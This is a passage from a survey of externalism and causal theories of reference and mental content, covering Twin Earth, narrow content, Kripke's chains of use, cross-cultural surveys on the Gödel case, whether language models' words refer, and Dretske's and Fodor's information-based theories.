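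Tim Crane similarly sees no reason to credit Alf with different concepts in the two communities, since he would behave the same way in either. On Crane's view, Alf has the concept of tharthritis and a true belief about his thigh in both communities, and in the actual one he merely uses the wrong word for tharthritis. Segal adds that for a doctor, "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" express one concept. Alf fears that he has arthritis in his thigh but not that he has an inflammation of the joints there, so the two phrases must express different concepts for him. Segal concludes that Alf and the doctor cannot be thinking the same thing, however willing Alf is to accept correction.

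Farkas's *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?* (2003) makes the most general objection of this sort. She starts from Burge's case of a man, whom she calls Sebastian, who has learned to recognise small dark marks on a surface. The marks are nearly always shadows. In another possible world they are all cracks, which look the same, and Sebastian has no inclination to touch them to find out what they are. Burge says he acquires the concept *shadow* in the first world and *crack* in the second. Farkas says he acquires a single concept, *crackdow*, which applies to both shadows and cracks.

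Farkas then asks the reader to imagine having only ever seen cracks less than half a centimetre deep. The reader's concept of a crack would still include deeper ones. The samples from which anyone learns a word share many accidental properties, such as being young or cold, and most of these plainly do not limit what the word applies to. Farkas thinks that a property limits what the word applies to only if it makes a difference from the thinker's own point of view, in which case something inside the thinker will correspond to that difference.

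An externalist can reply that hidden structure differs from accidental properties because people who use a word like "water" may care about whatever makes the samples behave as they do, even if they don't know what it is. Oscar and his twin can share that interest without differing internally, but the interest picks out H2O for one and XYZ for the other. The disagreement is then about whether ordinary speakers in 1750 had such an interest, and the answer may differ for "water", "aluminium" and "crack".

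### Narrow content

Other internalists accept that the twins' thoughts differ in wide content but hold that they also share a narrow content, which all intrinsic duplicates have in common. In 1987 Fodor proposed that a narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. The function for Oscar's "water" thoughts maps Earth to contents about H2O and Twin Earth to contents about XYZ. The twins share this function, but their thoughts have different wide contents because they live in different contexts. The word "I" works in much the same way, since two people who say "I am hungry" follow the same rule but make different claims.

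This gives up (b) as a thesis about reference, because the function picks out nothing until someone supplies the surroundings. Calling the function a content is also odd, because it does not represent anything as being so. Fodor agreed that the function was only potentially content, and he stopped relying on it in the 1990s.

David Chalmers's two-dimensional theory partly answers this complaint. He gives a thought like "water is H2O" two sets of truth conditions. The first applies to other possible worlds while holding fixed what water is in the actual world, and the twins differ in this set. The second depends on what the thinker would rationally conclude on learning what the actual world is like. Someone should conclude that water is H2O if they learn that the lakes around them have always contained H2O, and that it is XYZ if they learn that the lakes have always contained XYZ. Oscar and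 his twin would draw the same conclusions from the same information, so they share the second set. Unlike Fodor's function, this set captures how a thinker takes the world to be, roughly that the clear, drinkable liquid around here has a certain make-up. It applies to "centred worlds", which are possible worlds with a particular individual and time marked in them, because "around here" picks out nothing without a centre.

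Brian Loar defended a similar division with a variation on Burge's case. Jane misunderstands "arthritis" as Alf does, but she has also learned the French word "arthrite" correctly and does not realise that both words name the same disease. She applies the French word to her knee and the English one to her thigh. Each belief seems to make the sentence "Jane believes that she has arthritis" true. If a French doctor cured her "arthrite", she would keep looking for a cure for her "arthritis". Predicting this requires distinguishing the two beliefs, which the sentence does not do. Loar inferred that the words in a belief report are a poor guide to the content that explains behaviour, so differences in such reports do not show that this content is wide. Robert Stalnaker and Bryan Frances replied that the content that explains behaviour might be wide too.

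In *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that nothing narrow can serve the purposes for which philosophers want content. Assigning the same thing to every thought would be narrow, but it is hard to find a narrow assignment that also helps to determine whether thoughts are true. They imagine a man whose left and right halves mirror each other exactly, and who has two matching thoughts at once, one about an object on his left and one about an object on his right. Nothing intrinsic distinguishes the thoughts, so they must have the same narrow content. But one can be true while the other is false, even though both have the same thinker, time and world, and therefore the same centred world. Narrow content and a centred world are therefore not enough to determine whether each thought is true.

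A two-dimensionalist can mark the thought itself, or the experience it is based on, as well as the thinker and the time. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that with each addition, the narrow content determines less and the list of circumstances determines more. Their example is far-fetched, but it damages the claim that narrow contents have ordinary truth conditions. Internalists had hoped that having such truth conditions was the advantage of Chalmers's version over Fodor's.

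### Where the thinker ends

Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, denies an assumption that all sides so far have shared, that there is a clear line between a thinker and the surroundings. She argues that each proposed way of drawing the line either misclassifies some well-known view or is uninformative. For example, if the thinker's intrinsic properties are the physical ones inside the skin, as (b) implies, then Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, counts as an externalist, because he denied that physical properties of any sort fix what a person thinks.

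Drawing the line between internal and external at the skin, without mentioning physics, runs into trouble with a case that Farkas devised in another paper. In 1750 one twin has meningitis, and the other has a disease with the same symptoms and the same name but caused by a different bacterium. If Oscar's "water" refers to H2O and his twin's to XYZ, then by the same reasoning these twins refer to different diseases when they say "meningitis". The case ought to trouble an internalist as much as Putnam's did. But the bacteria are inside the patients' skulls, so the patients are not intrinsic duplicates, and the difference between their thoughts does not threaten internalism defined this way.

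Farkas suggests that the internal consists of whatever makes a difference to how things seem to the thinker. Gertler objects that this makes externalism incompatible by definition with knowing one's own thoughts, though most externalists think they can explain such knowledge. She also considers counting a property as intrinsic if a thinker could have it without the existence of some concrete thing distinct from the thinker. This sorts the famous views correctly, but only because "distinct from the thinker" restates what needed explaining. She recommends giving up the debate in its present form.

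Claim (b) is still precise, because it specifies the physical properties involved, and Twin Earth is still a test of it. The meningitis case changes the significance of the Twin Earth result. The bacterium matters for the same reason XYZ does, because what the speaker's word refers to depends on a fact the speaker cannot detect, whether that fact is inside or outside the speaker's body.

### What people say about the cases

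Much of this depends on the verdict that XYZ is not water, which philosophers long assumed anyone would share. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe put the question to 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story about a Twin Earth liquid, metal or animal that lacked the hidden structure of water, gold or tigers. It had the familiar appearance in only half the versions. Participants chose among three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that in a sense it was but, considering what it really means to be water, in a sense it was not truly water at all.

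| Kind, with the familiar appearance | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

So only a quarter gave Putnam's verdict on water. When the liquid did not look or behave like water either, 81 per cent said it was not water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For substances with the familiar appearance, they gave an average of 4.73 to the claim that "there's a sense in which" the substance is a member and 4.39 to the claim that it is not truly one. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

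The setting also affected people's judgments. Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people Twin Earth stories about a university's rule on material for science tests, a town's rule on things like home pools, or no particular setting. People were more willing to count the liquid as water under the town's rule than under the university's. A story about genetically modified salmon produced the same contrast among 150 online participants and 193 graduate students, most of them from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so inattention is unlikely to explain it.

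Tobia and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people apply two separate standards to natural kinds, one based on appearance and one on hidden causes. They acknowledge that people might instead be using a single standard that comes in degrees, just as someone might say that a man of five feet eleven is tall in one sense but not in another. The three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019) support the idea of a single standard that comes in degrees. Participants treated both appearance and underlying nature as central, and their judgments varied gradually with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones.

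Neither set of results is enough to defend (b). In *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, Martí describes externalism as the view that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can contribute to reference. Those facts need not determine reference alone. If "water" has one sense whose reference depends on hidden structure, Oscar and his twin refer to different things when they use the word in that sense. The results do count against the idea that structure alone determines what "water" refers to, and against any argument whose only support is that everyone finds Putnam's verdict obvious.

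The participants in these surveys live after the discovery that water is H2O, so their answers do not show how a speaker in 1750 would have used the word. Segal and Zemach disagree with Putnam about this. The participants were also classifying liquids and animals, not saying what a duplicate believes, so the surveys do not test whether conclusions about words extend to beliefs. But on almost any theory, how people are disposed to apply a word is evidence about what it refers to, though not conclusive evidence.

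Philosophers are less united than the textbooks suggest. Of the 931 philosophers from 99 departments who answered the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 51.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another 20 per cent favoured internalism, and 29 per cent gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, 26.35 per cent favoured internalism, or 21.93 per cent counting only those who chose that answer alone, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The question did not specify a kind of content, so someone who believed in both wide and narrow content, as Fodor did in 1987, could reasonably have given either answer.

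## Chains of use that tie words to things

Twin Earth suggests that what "water" refers to depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, but it does not explain how a word becomes connected with one thing in those surroundings. The connection is hardest to explain for things the speaker has never encountered. For example, people talk about Aristotle, often while knowing very little about him. Saul Kripke gave an influential answer in his 1970 Princeton lectures, which became the book *Naming and Necessity*. On his account, people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about because they got the name from other people.

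### Naming and passing on

On Kripke's account, someone first names a thing, either in its presence, as parents name a baby, or by a description, as when an astronomer decides to call whatever is disturbing a planet's orbit "Neptune". The name then spreads as each new speaker picks it up from an earlier one. Kripke's example was Richard Feynman. Someone who has overheard his name may know only that he is a famous physicist, which does not distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann. This person can still refer to Feynman because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to him.

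A causal connection of this sort is not enough. Kripke says that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would suit his pet aardvark, he is not using it to refer to the emperor, although he would not have chosen it if the emperor had never had it. He therefore adds that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from.

If this account is right, claim (b), that a thinker's present intrinsic properties fix reference, is false for names. Two physically identical speakers could have acquired the name "Feynman" through chains that began with the naming of different babies, and they would then use it to refer to different people. The account is compatible with claim (c), which includes the world's whole history among the facts that fix reference, and that history contains the christenings, conversations and books that make up the chains.

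### Gödel and Schmidt

Kripke argued against the description theory of names, which he attributed to Frege and Bertrand Russell. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) divide the theory into two claims: that competent speakers associate a description with every name, and that the name refers to whatever uniquely or best fits that description.

Kripke's best-known counterexample concerns the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Many people know nothing about Gödel except that he proved this theorem, so the only description they associate with his name fits Schmidt. According to the description theory, they have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel", but Kripke thought they clearly have not.

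*Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) gives a real case. Most people who have heard of Giuseppe Peano know him only as the inventor of the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind invented them. If the description theory were true, these people would refer to Dedekind when they said "Peano", and they would be right to say that Peano invented the axioms. They seem instead to have a false belief about Peano.

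A name can also refer when nobody fits the description. Kripke points out that the story of Jonah and the great fish may be a legend about a real prophet. If so, Jonah existed, even though no one did what the Bible says he did.

David Lewis and Frederick Kroon developed versions of the description theory in which the description mentions the chain itself, such as "the person at the origin of the use of 'Gödel' that I picked up". This description fits Gödel and not Schmidt, but only because there is a chain for it to describe. The remaining disagreement is about whether speakers must have the chain in mind. Young children use names successfully, though they probably have no thoughts about where the names came from.

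### Surveys about the Gödel case

Kripke's argument relies on readers sharing his judgment about Gödel. Machery and colleagues tested whether people do, using 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all of whom read the material in English. Earlier psychological experiments had suggested that East Asians rely more on similarity when classifying things and Westerners more on causation, so Machery and colleagues predicted that the Chinese students would agree with Kripke less often.

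Each student read two stories modelled on the Gödel case and two modelled on the Jonah case. In one of the Gödel stories, John has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The students had to say whether, when John uses the name "Gödel", he is talking about the person who really made the discovery or the person who took the manuscript and claimed the credit. They scored one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke.

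| Average score out of 2 | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah stories | 1.23 | 1.32 |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant on the Gödel stories but not on the Jonah stories. Students within each group also disagreed considerably. About 43 per cent of the Western students' answers to the Gödel stories went against Kripke, and about 32 per cent of the Chinese students' answers agreed with him.

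Many experiments followed. Van Dongen and colleagues collected 13 studies, with 61 versions of the stories and 4,691 participants. They note that the effect varies considerably within and between studies, and that nobody has convincingly explained when to expect it. *What is in a name* (2018) found the difference already present between English-speaking and Chinese-speaking children at age seven. More recently, five online replications with over 2,000 Mandarin speakers again found a robust cultural difference for the Gödel case, but no consistent one for the Jonah or Twin Earth cases.

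Philosophers disagree about what the answers measure. "Talking about" can concern what a name refers to or whom the speaker has in mind. Kripke himself drew this distinction. In his example, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say that Jones is raking leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, but in a sense they are talking about Smith. A student who chose Schmidt may have meant only that John has the discoverer of the theorem in mind. The cultural difference appeared again in experiments with people from Norway and Bangladesh, 75 of whom answered in English and 60 in their own languages. But nearly everyone who disagreed with Kripke gave the answers expected of people thinking about whom the speaker had in mind, not those the description theory predicts.

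The question is also ambiguous. It could be about the person John thinks he is talking about, or the person he is talking about given what the narrator knows. When experimenters removed this ambiguity, Western participants tended to agree with Kripke, but most East Asian participants still did not.

Ding and Liu find another ambiguity, this time in the description. "The man who proved the theorem" may state a brute fact, which fits Schmidt, or a social fact about who gets the credit, which fits Gödel. Their experiments indicate that this ambiguity affects how many people seem to agree with Kripke, but Ding and Liu do not dispute the difference between cultures. The social reading does little to help the description theory, since Gödel gets the credit partly because people use "Gödel" to refer to him, and that reference is what the theory was supposed to explain.

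Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, tested how people use names instead of asking them what names refer to. Seven of their eight tests did not reproduce the variation that Machery and colleagues had reported. Tests of use are better evidence than such questions, since what a name refers to depends on how people use it, not on their opinions about an imaginary speaker. But Devitt and Porot had also expected people's intuitions about reference to be unreliable, and their results did not show this.

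In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues conclude that philosophers should stop drawing philosophical conclusions from theories of reference. In *What Kripke Should have Said*, Stanley (2008) sees little wider significance in the finding and notes that the Gödel case was only one of Kripke's many empirical arguments against the description theory. Even if some people use names descriptively, this would not save claim (b), because if someone other than Gödel or Schmidt had discovered the theorem, an exact duplicate of John who used "Gödel" descriptively would refer to that person.

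### How "Madagascar" moved

A theory on which chains of use preserve reference despite ignorance and error may also imply that a name keeps its original referent after the referent has changed. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" comes from a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He meant to use the name as they did, and later speakers meant to use it as their predecessors had. Kripke's conditions therefore seem to be met at every link, which implies that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, although it clearly refers to the island.

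Kripke accepted the example. In an addition to his lectures, he suggested that a present intention to refer to the island overrides the earlier intention to preserve the name's reference, and said the matter deserved further discussion. His suggestion plausibly describes the outcome, but it does not explain when one intention overrides the other.

Evans thought that reference depends on the causal connection between a thing and the information speakers associate with a name, and that Kripke had focused on the wrong connection. On his view, the name refers to the dominant source of that information, even if something else fits the information better. Most of what people believe about Madagascar comes from the island, by way of travellers and maps, so the name now refers to the island.

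Evans illustrated dominance with an impostor who takes Napoleon's place. If the switch had happened in 1814, most of what historians believe about "Napoleon" would still have come from the original man, and they would be wrong about who fought at Waterloo. If it had happened while Napoleon was still an unknown young officer, most of their information would have come from the impostor, and "Napoleon" would refer to the impostor.

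Michael Devitt kept Kripke's idea that a naming connects a name with its bearer, but added that people renew the connection whenever they use the name while dealing directly with the bearer. He calls each connection a grounding. "Madagascar" was first grounded in the mainland, but generations then used the name for the island, and those groundings eventually predominated. During the change, the name may have referred partly to each place, an idea Devitt adapted from Hartry Field.

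Both repairs explain how reference can change without anyone deciding to change it, but neither specifies exactly when it changes. This may be acceptable, since there may have been no exact point for "Madagascar". A more serious concern is that both theories start from mental states that already have content. Koch observes in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that Evans understands information as something like beliefs, and Devitt speaks of the thoughts that lead a person to use a name. These theories may explain what "Napoleon" refers to, but unless they can give a similar causal account of beliefs, they do not explain how anyone's beliefs come to be about anything.

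### The cat, its species and its surface

Each naming or grounding also raises what Devitt and Kim Sterelny called the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Suppose someone looks at a cat and names it Nana. The cat causes the visual experience, but so do the part of its surface that faces the viewer and the cat as it is during that minute. Light travels to the viewer's eyes along the same path in each case. A causal account has to explain why "Nana" names the whole animal throughout its life.

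Words for kinds have the same problem, as Zemach's objection about the phrase "same liquid" suggested. The cat is also a mammal, an animal and perhaps a pet, so someone who points to it and introduces a word for "things of this kind" is pointing to a member of several kinds. Adding a dog to the samples rules out the cat species, but any set of samples will still belong to several kinds.

In their solution, Devitt and Sterelny concede to description theorists that the namer must think of the thing under some general category, such as *animal*. This description only has to settle what sort of thing the name applies to, because perception singles out Nana. If the namer had been looking at a shadow, there would be no animal for the name to refer to, and the naming would fail.

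This explains the name "Nana", but it assumes the namer can already think of animals. Samples belong to many kinds, so if the concept *animal* also got its reference from samples, something must have determined which kind it applied to. Another concept could settle that, but its own reference would need explaining. Devitt and Sterelny complained that description theories only pass the problem from one word to another, but their own account does the same with category terms unless some of those terms get their reference in another way.

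A physicalist might appeal to how the namer would go on to use the name. Someone who has named a cat "Nana" will use the name again when the cat turns round, or when they see it the next day, which suggests that they did not name only the surface they saw or a minute of the cat's life. But the same person may also call a different cat "Nana" in poor light. A theory that relies on how people are disposed to use a name must therefore distinguish the uses that fix its reference from the mistakes. Theories that explain content by lawful connections face the same difficulty, called the disjunction problem.

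### The intention to keep the reference

Kripke's account of transmission also assumes that speakers intend to use a name with the same reference as another speaker. A naturalistic theory would have to explain this intention, because it is a mental state whose content concerns reference. Kripke acknowledged that his outline took such intentions for granted and did not eliminate the notion of reference. His account may still be true, and if people can already form intentions, it explains how the names they use refer to people they have never met. But it does not meet the condition in claim (d), which requires a theory in non-semantic, non-mental terms.

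The condition can be weakened considerably, and Koch considers several versions of it. It cannot require speakers to intend, each time they use a name, to refer to a particular person they already have in mind, because Kripke's examples were meant to show that people can refer to someone without knowing who that person is. According to Koch, speakers also don't need to intend each time to refer to whoever other people call by that name, since they mostly use names automatically. He concludes that when a speaker learns a name, something must connect their use of it with earlier uses. After that, the name keeps its reference unless the speaker forms a contrary intention, such as deciding to give the name to an aardvark.

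Koch thinks an initial intention to follow other people's usage provides this connection for human beings. He also asks what the intention is for. If its purpose is to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses, a mechanism without intentions might do the same job. But it is hard to specify, without mentioning reference, what has to continue. Copying the sound is not enough, because someone who names an aardvark Napoleon copies the sound but no longer uses it to refer to the emperor.

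### Language models as a test

Language models let philosophers test which parts of the chain are necessary. A model trained only on text has never perceived Peano, and whether it has intentions is controversial, but people who were part of the chain wrote much of the text. The debate is mostly about whether the names in a model's output refer to anything, which is a different question from whether the model understands them.

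Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare a student, Luke, with a group of ants. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which falsely credits Peano with Gödel's theorem. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence would, like Putnam's ant, have said nothing. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

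Sceptics argue that models receive only the forms of words, and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training data have histories, which may connect a model's words to the world even if the model has no access to those histories. They do not claim to have shown that the words refer, because reference may also require an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models have one. They add that it would be unfair to expect more of models than of young children.

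Koch argues that models can do without the intention. He assumes that they have no mental states, but says that training makes them use words in the same way as the texts they learn from, which ensures the continuity that a human speaker gets from an intention. Training directly rewards a model for reproducing patterns of words, so Koch's argument works only if reproducing those patterns also preserves what the words refer to. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's uses of names are connected to human chains, but argues that its outputs can still have a derivative meaning, which he connects with the intentions behind the model's design.

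In a simpler case, copying preserves reference without any intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They say the same of a program that copies single words at random from its data. But if such a program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word might keep its meaning without the whole string being a sentence. They think language models can produce new sentences that are meaningful in this derivative way, because the models are sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible. Models trained on gibberish, for example, would very probably produce gibberish.

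New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state facts about them under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no earlier use connects it with him. The person who wrote the prompt might supply the missing intention. Lederman and Mahowald object that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. They think the case is some evidence that models themselves have intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to the view that a system has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour.

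Kripke's account allows another explanation, since people can introduce a name by a description. The words "Committee of Public Safety" have their own chains of use, so the invented name could refer to whoever fits the description. But something must still connect the name to the description, and in human cases a speaker's decision does that.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look for a substitute for the naming stage. They imagine a neural network that rates loan applicants, and suggest that its "high risk" output is about high risk because its designers trained it on cases they had labelled as high or low risk. The qua problem arises here too. If a programmer wrongly labels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk, the network may represent *high risk*, or it may represent *high risk or one of A, B and C*. Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of content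 that gives the system's users the most knowledge. This may be sensible for a tool, but knowledge has content too, so their principle cannot explain content in general.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject most of this approach. They accept that causal chains may suit names and words for natural kinds, but doubt that they work for "democracy", "here" or "us". They also argue that people, not words, refer to things. On their view, the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data, and the difference is in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something. But a reader who suspected the same of the ants would be wrong, and the reader's state of mind cannot explain why. Baggio and Murphy allow that a model's text can be about electrons, though neither the model nor its words refer to them.

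Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the causal chains but argues that they leave out how context selects a referent. "Paris", for example, can refer to the capital of France or to a town in Texas, and chains of use lead to both. Rhee proposes that speakers rely on a referential profile, a structured pattern of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections, and that training gives a model a numerical version of it. Such a profile might explain how a speaker or a model uses the right chain for "Paris". It cannot replace the chain, because almost everything in Luke's profile for "Peano" fits Gödel better, and Luke is still talking about Peano.

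## Lawful connections between things and inner states

A name can pass from one speaker to another through a chain of use, but each chain begins with someone who can already think about the thing named. Causal theories of mental content try to explain how a person's inner states come to be about anything, without assuming other states that already have content. Most develop the simple idea that an inner state means whatever reliably causes it.

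### Natural signs and information

Smoke means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years. Philosophers call this natural meaning. It needs no interpreter, because the number of rings depended on the tree's age before anyone counted them. A physicalist can therefore hope to explain thought as a more elaborate form of natural meaning.

Dretske attempted this in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He started from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information an event generates. A throw of a fair die, for example, reduces six equally likely possibilities to one, and so generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. The figure is the same whichever face comes up, so it does not capture what someone learns by seeing a three. To capture that, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*,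 defines the content of a particular signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

- the probability that s is F, given r and k, is 1, and
- the probability that s is F, given k alone, is less than 1.

Here k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on one of the squares it could have reached. If she already knows that other pieces occupy all but one of the others, she also learns where the knight is. Since knowledge has content, including k in the definition might seem to assume what the theory should explain. Dretske answers that the same definition can account for this earlier knowledge, and that gauges and neurons can carry information without any k.

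The probabilities must reflect laws, not coincidences. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about its own room, but not about another room that happens to be just as warm, because its reading does not depend on the temperature there.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown and the information that it is a dog, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that it is a brown dog. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if every link met the threshold. But *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's theory, objects that a proper theory of observation must accept that some errors cannot be eliminated. If that is right, hardly any signal carries information by his standard. Dretske replies that such probability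 calculations always take some conditions for granted, such as that the spring in a gauge has not broken. He calls these channel conditions and admits that choosing them involves "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element".

### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

On this definition there is no false information. Dretske says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Brandl points out in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience* that this fits words like "know" and "remember", since nobody can know something false. But people can think false things, so the content of a thought cannot simply be the information it carries.

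Suppose a brain state, D, is a candidate for Ann's thought that there is a dog in front of her. She sees dogs 100 times, and 90 of these sightings cause D. She also sees foxes 100 times, and 10 of these, all in poor light, cause D. Nothing else causes D, and the figures reflect lawful probabilities. Given that Ann is in state D, the probability that she is seeing a dog is 0.9, but the probability that she is seeing a dog or a fox is 1. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so D carries the information that there is a dog or a fox, but not that there is a dog.

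If D means what it carries information about, then when a fox at dusk puts Ann into state D, she is correctly thinking that there is a dog or a fox. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous in 1984. A theorist could accept this result for foxes, but the same reasoning would make every mistaken thought correct, because anything that caused a state could count as part of what it meant.

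The problem also arises when Ann makes no mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may put her into state D, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observe, she has not mistaken the question for a dog. A causal theory still has to explain why D does not mean *dog or question about Fido*.

### Normal conditions and learning

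Stampe suggested a solution using tree rings. Trees add one ring a year in normal conditions, though drought can prevent it. He proposed that the rings represent a tree's age because of this yearly growth in normal conditions. Similarly, D means *dog* because only dogs cause it in good light, and the fox at dusk causes an error because the light is abnormal.

It is difficult to say what makes conditions normal. Fodor gives the example of a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. If either stays constant, the coin's diameter tracks the other. We have no reason to say that the diameter represents the air temperature and that a constant body temperature is merely a normal condition. A thermometer is different because people made it to measure temperature. Nobody made Ann's brain for a purpose, so the theory needs a natural substitute,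 such as biological function.

Someone could say that D means *dog* in good light and *dog or fox* in poor light, and normal conditions alone do not rule this out. Fodor makes the same point about a tree in which insects have bored marks that look like extra rings. The marks could be a false record of the tree's age or an accurate record of the insects.

Normal conditions do not remove all the unwanted causes either. Even in good light, Ann may start thinking about dogs because she was thinking about cats. Boghossian uses a similar case in *Naturalizing Content*, in which thinking about horses leads to thinking about cows, to argue that one thought can cause another without anything having gone wrong.

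Dretske's own solution relied on learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's mistakes, until the child has an inner state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", this state represents the aeroplane as a bird, because it developed to carry the information that something is a bird. On this view, D means *dog* because Ann learned to go into D when she saw dogs.

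The account also helps with a version of the qua problem, the question of which of a sample's properties a word or thought picks out. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so a child who learns about water also receives information about oxygen. Dretske answers that the child has not become sensitive to oxygen, which a teacher could check by presenting other things that contain it, such as rust or air. On his account, what the child's thought picks out depends on which properties of the signals cause the child's response.

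Fodor objects that nobody can say when learning ends, and that the account does not allow innate states to be false. His main objection is that if Ann had seen a fox at dusk while she was still learning, it would have put her into state D, just as it did later. So the connection she acquired was with dogs or foxes all along, even if no fox appeared while she was learning. Dretske could reply that her teacher would have corrected her. But if this is because the teacher wanted D to mean *dog*, the theory explains the content of Ann's thought by the content of the teacher's. Feedback from the world would avoid this problem, but it would still have to distinguish dogs from foxes at dusk.

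According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) holds that a basic symbol for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members cause it most efficiently. The theory counts only actual encounters, not what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose dogs caused Ann's symbol D in 90 per cent of her encounters with them, and foxes in only 10 per cent. D then refers to dogs, even if she met so many foxes that they caused D more often in total. But the most efficient cause can be the wrong one. A child who rarely sees pigs may think of one more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing one. If questions count as a natural kind, the theory implies that the child's thought refers to the question.

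### The dog and its image

A dog causes D only through the light it reflects and the image this light forms on Ann's retinas. A causal theory has to explain why D means the dog and not something else in this chain. This is the distance problem, or distality problem. If D means that Ann's eyes contain a doglike image, then Ann again makes no mistake when the fox at dusk causes D, because the fox does produce such an image.

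Suppose doglike images always cause D and nothing else causes it. Of the 200 animals Ann saw, 90 dogs and 10 foxes produced such images. The table below compares three things D might mean.

| What D might mean | Probability of this, given D | Probability of D, given this |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dog or fox | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doglike image | 1 | 1 |

If D refers to whatever is most probable given D, it cannot refer to *dog*. If D instead refers to whatever makes D most probable, *dog* is a better candidate than *dog or fox*, which solves the disjunction problem, but the retinal image is a better candidate than either. Rupert's theory avoids this result only because retinal images are presumably not a natural kind.

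More complicated formulas do not seem to help. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and 240 hybrids of them. Some handled the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none handled both. This is strong evidence against deriving content from probabilities alone. It does not rule out theories that add something else, such as Karen Neander's, which uses biological functions.

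### Asymmetric dependence

In 1984 Fodor was prepared to combine normal conditions with natural functions, and to accept that beliefs formed when the mind is working normally must be true. He later rejected the whole approach, since thoughts about cows have all sorts of causes and are about cows anyway. What he proposed instead was that the cause that fixes content is the one on which the other causes depend. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, sets out a version with three clauses. Applied to Ann, it says that D means *dog* if:

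1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. If it is also a law that something else causes D, that law depends on the law about dogs, and the law about dogs does not depend on it.
3. Things other than dogs sometimes actually cause D.

The law in clause 1 can have exceptions, as the laws of geology do. Clause 2 is the theory's central idea, which Fodor called asymmetric dependence. Clause 3 requires that the state have some actual causes, but these need not be dogs. Fodor also tried a stronger requirement, that the thing represented has actually caused the state.

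The dependence in clause 2 has to hold in the present. Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell only because food had made them salivate, but salivating does not mean *food*. Fodor excludes such cases by requiring that breaking one connection now would immediately break the other.

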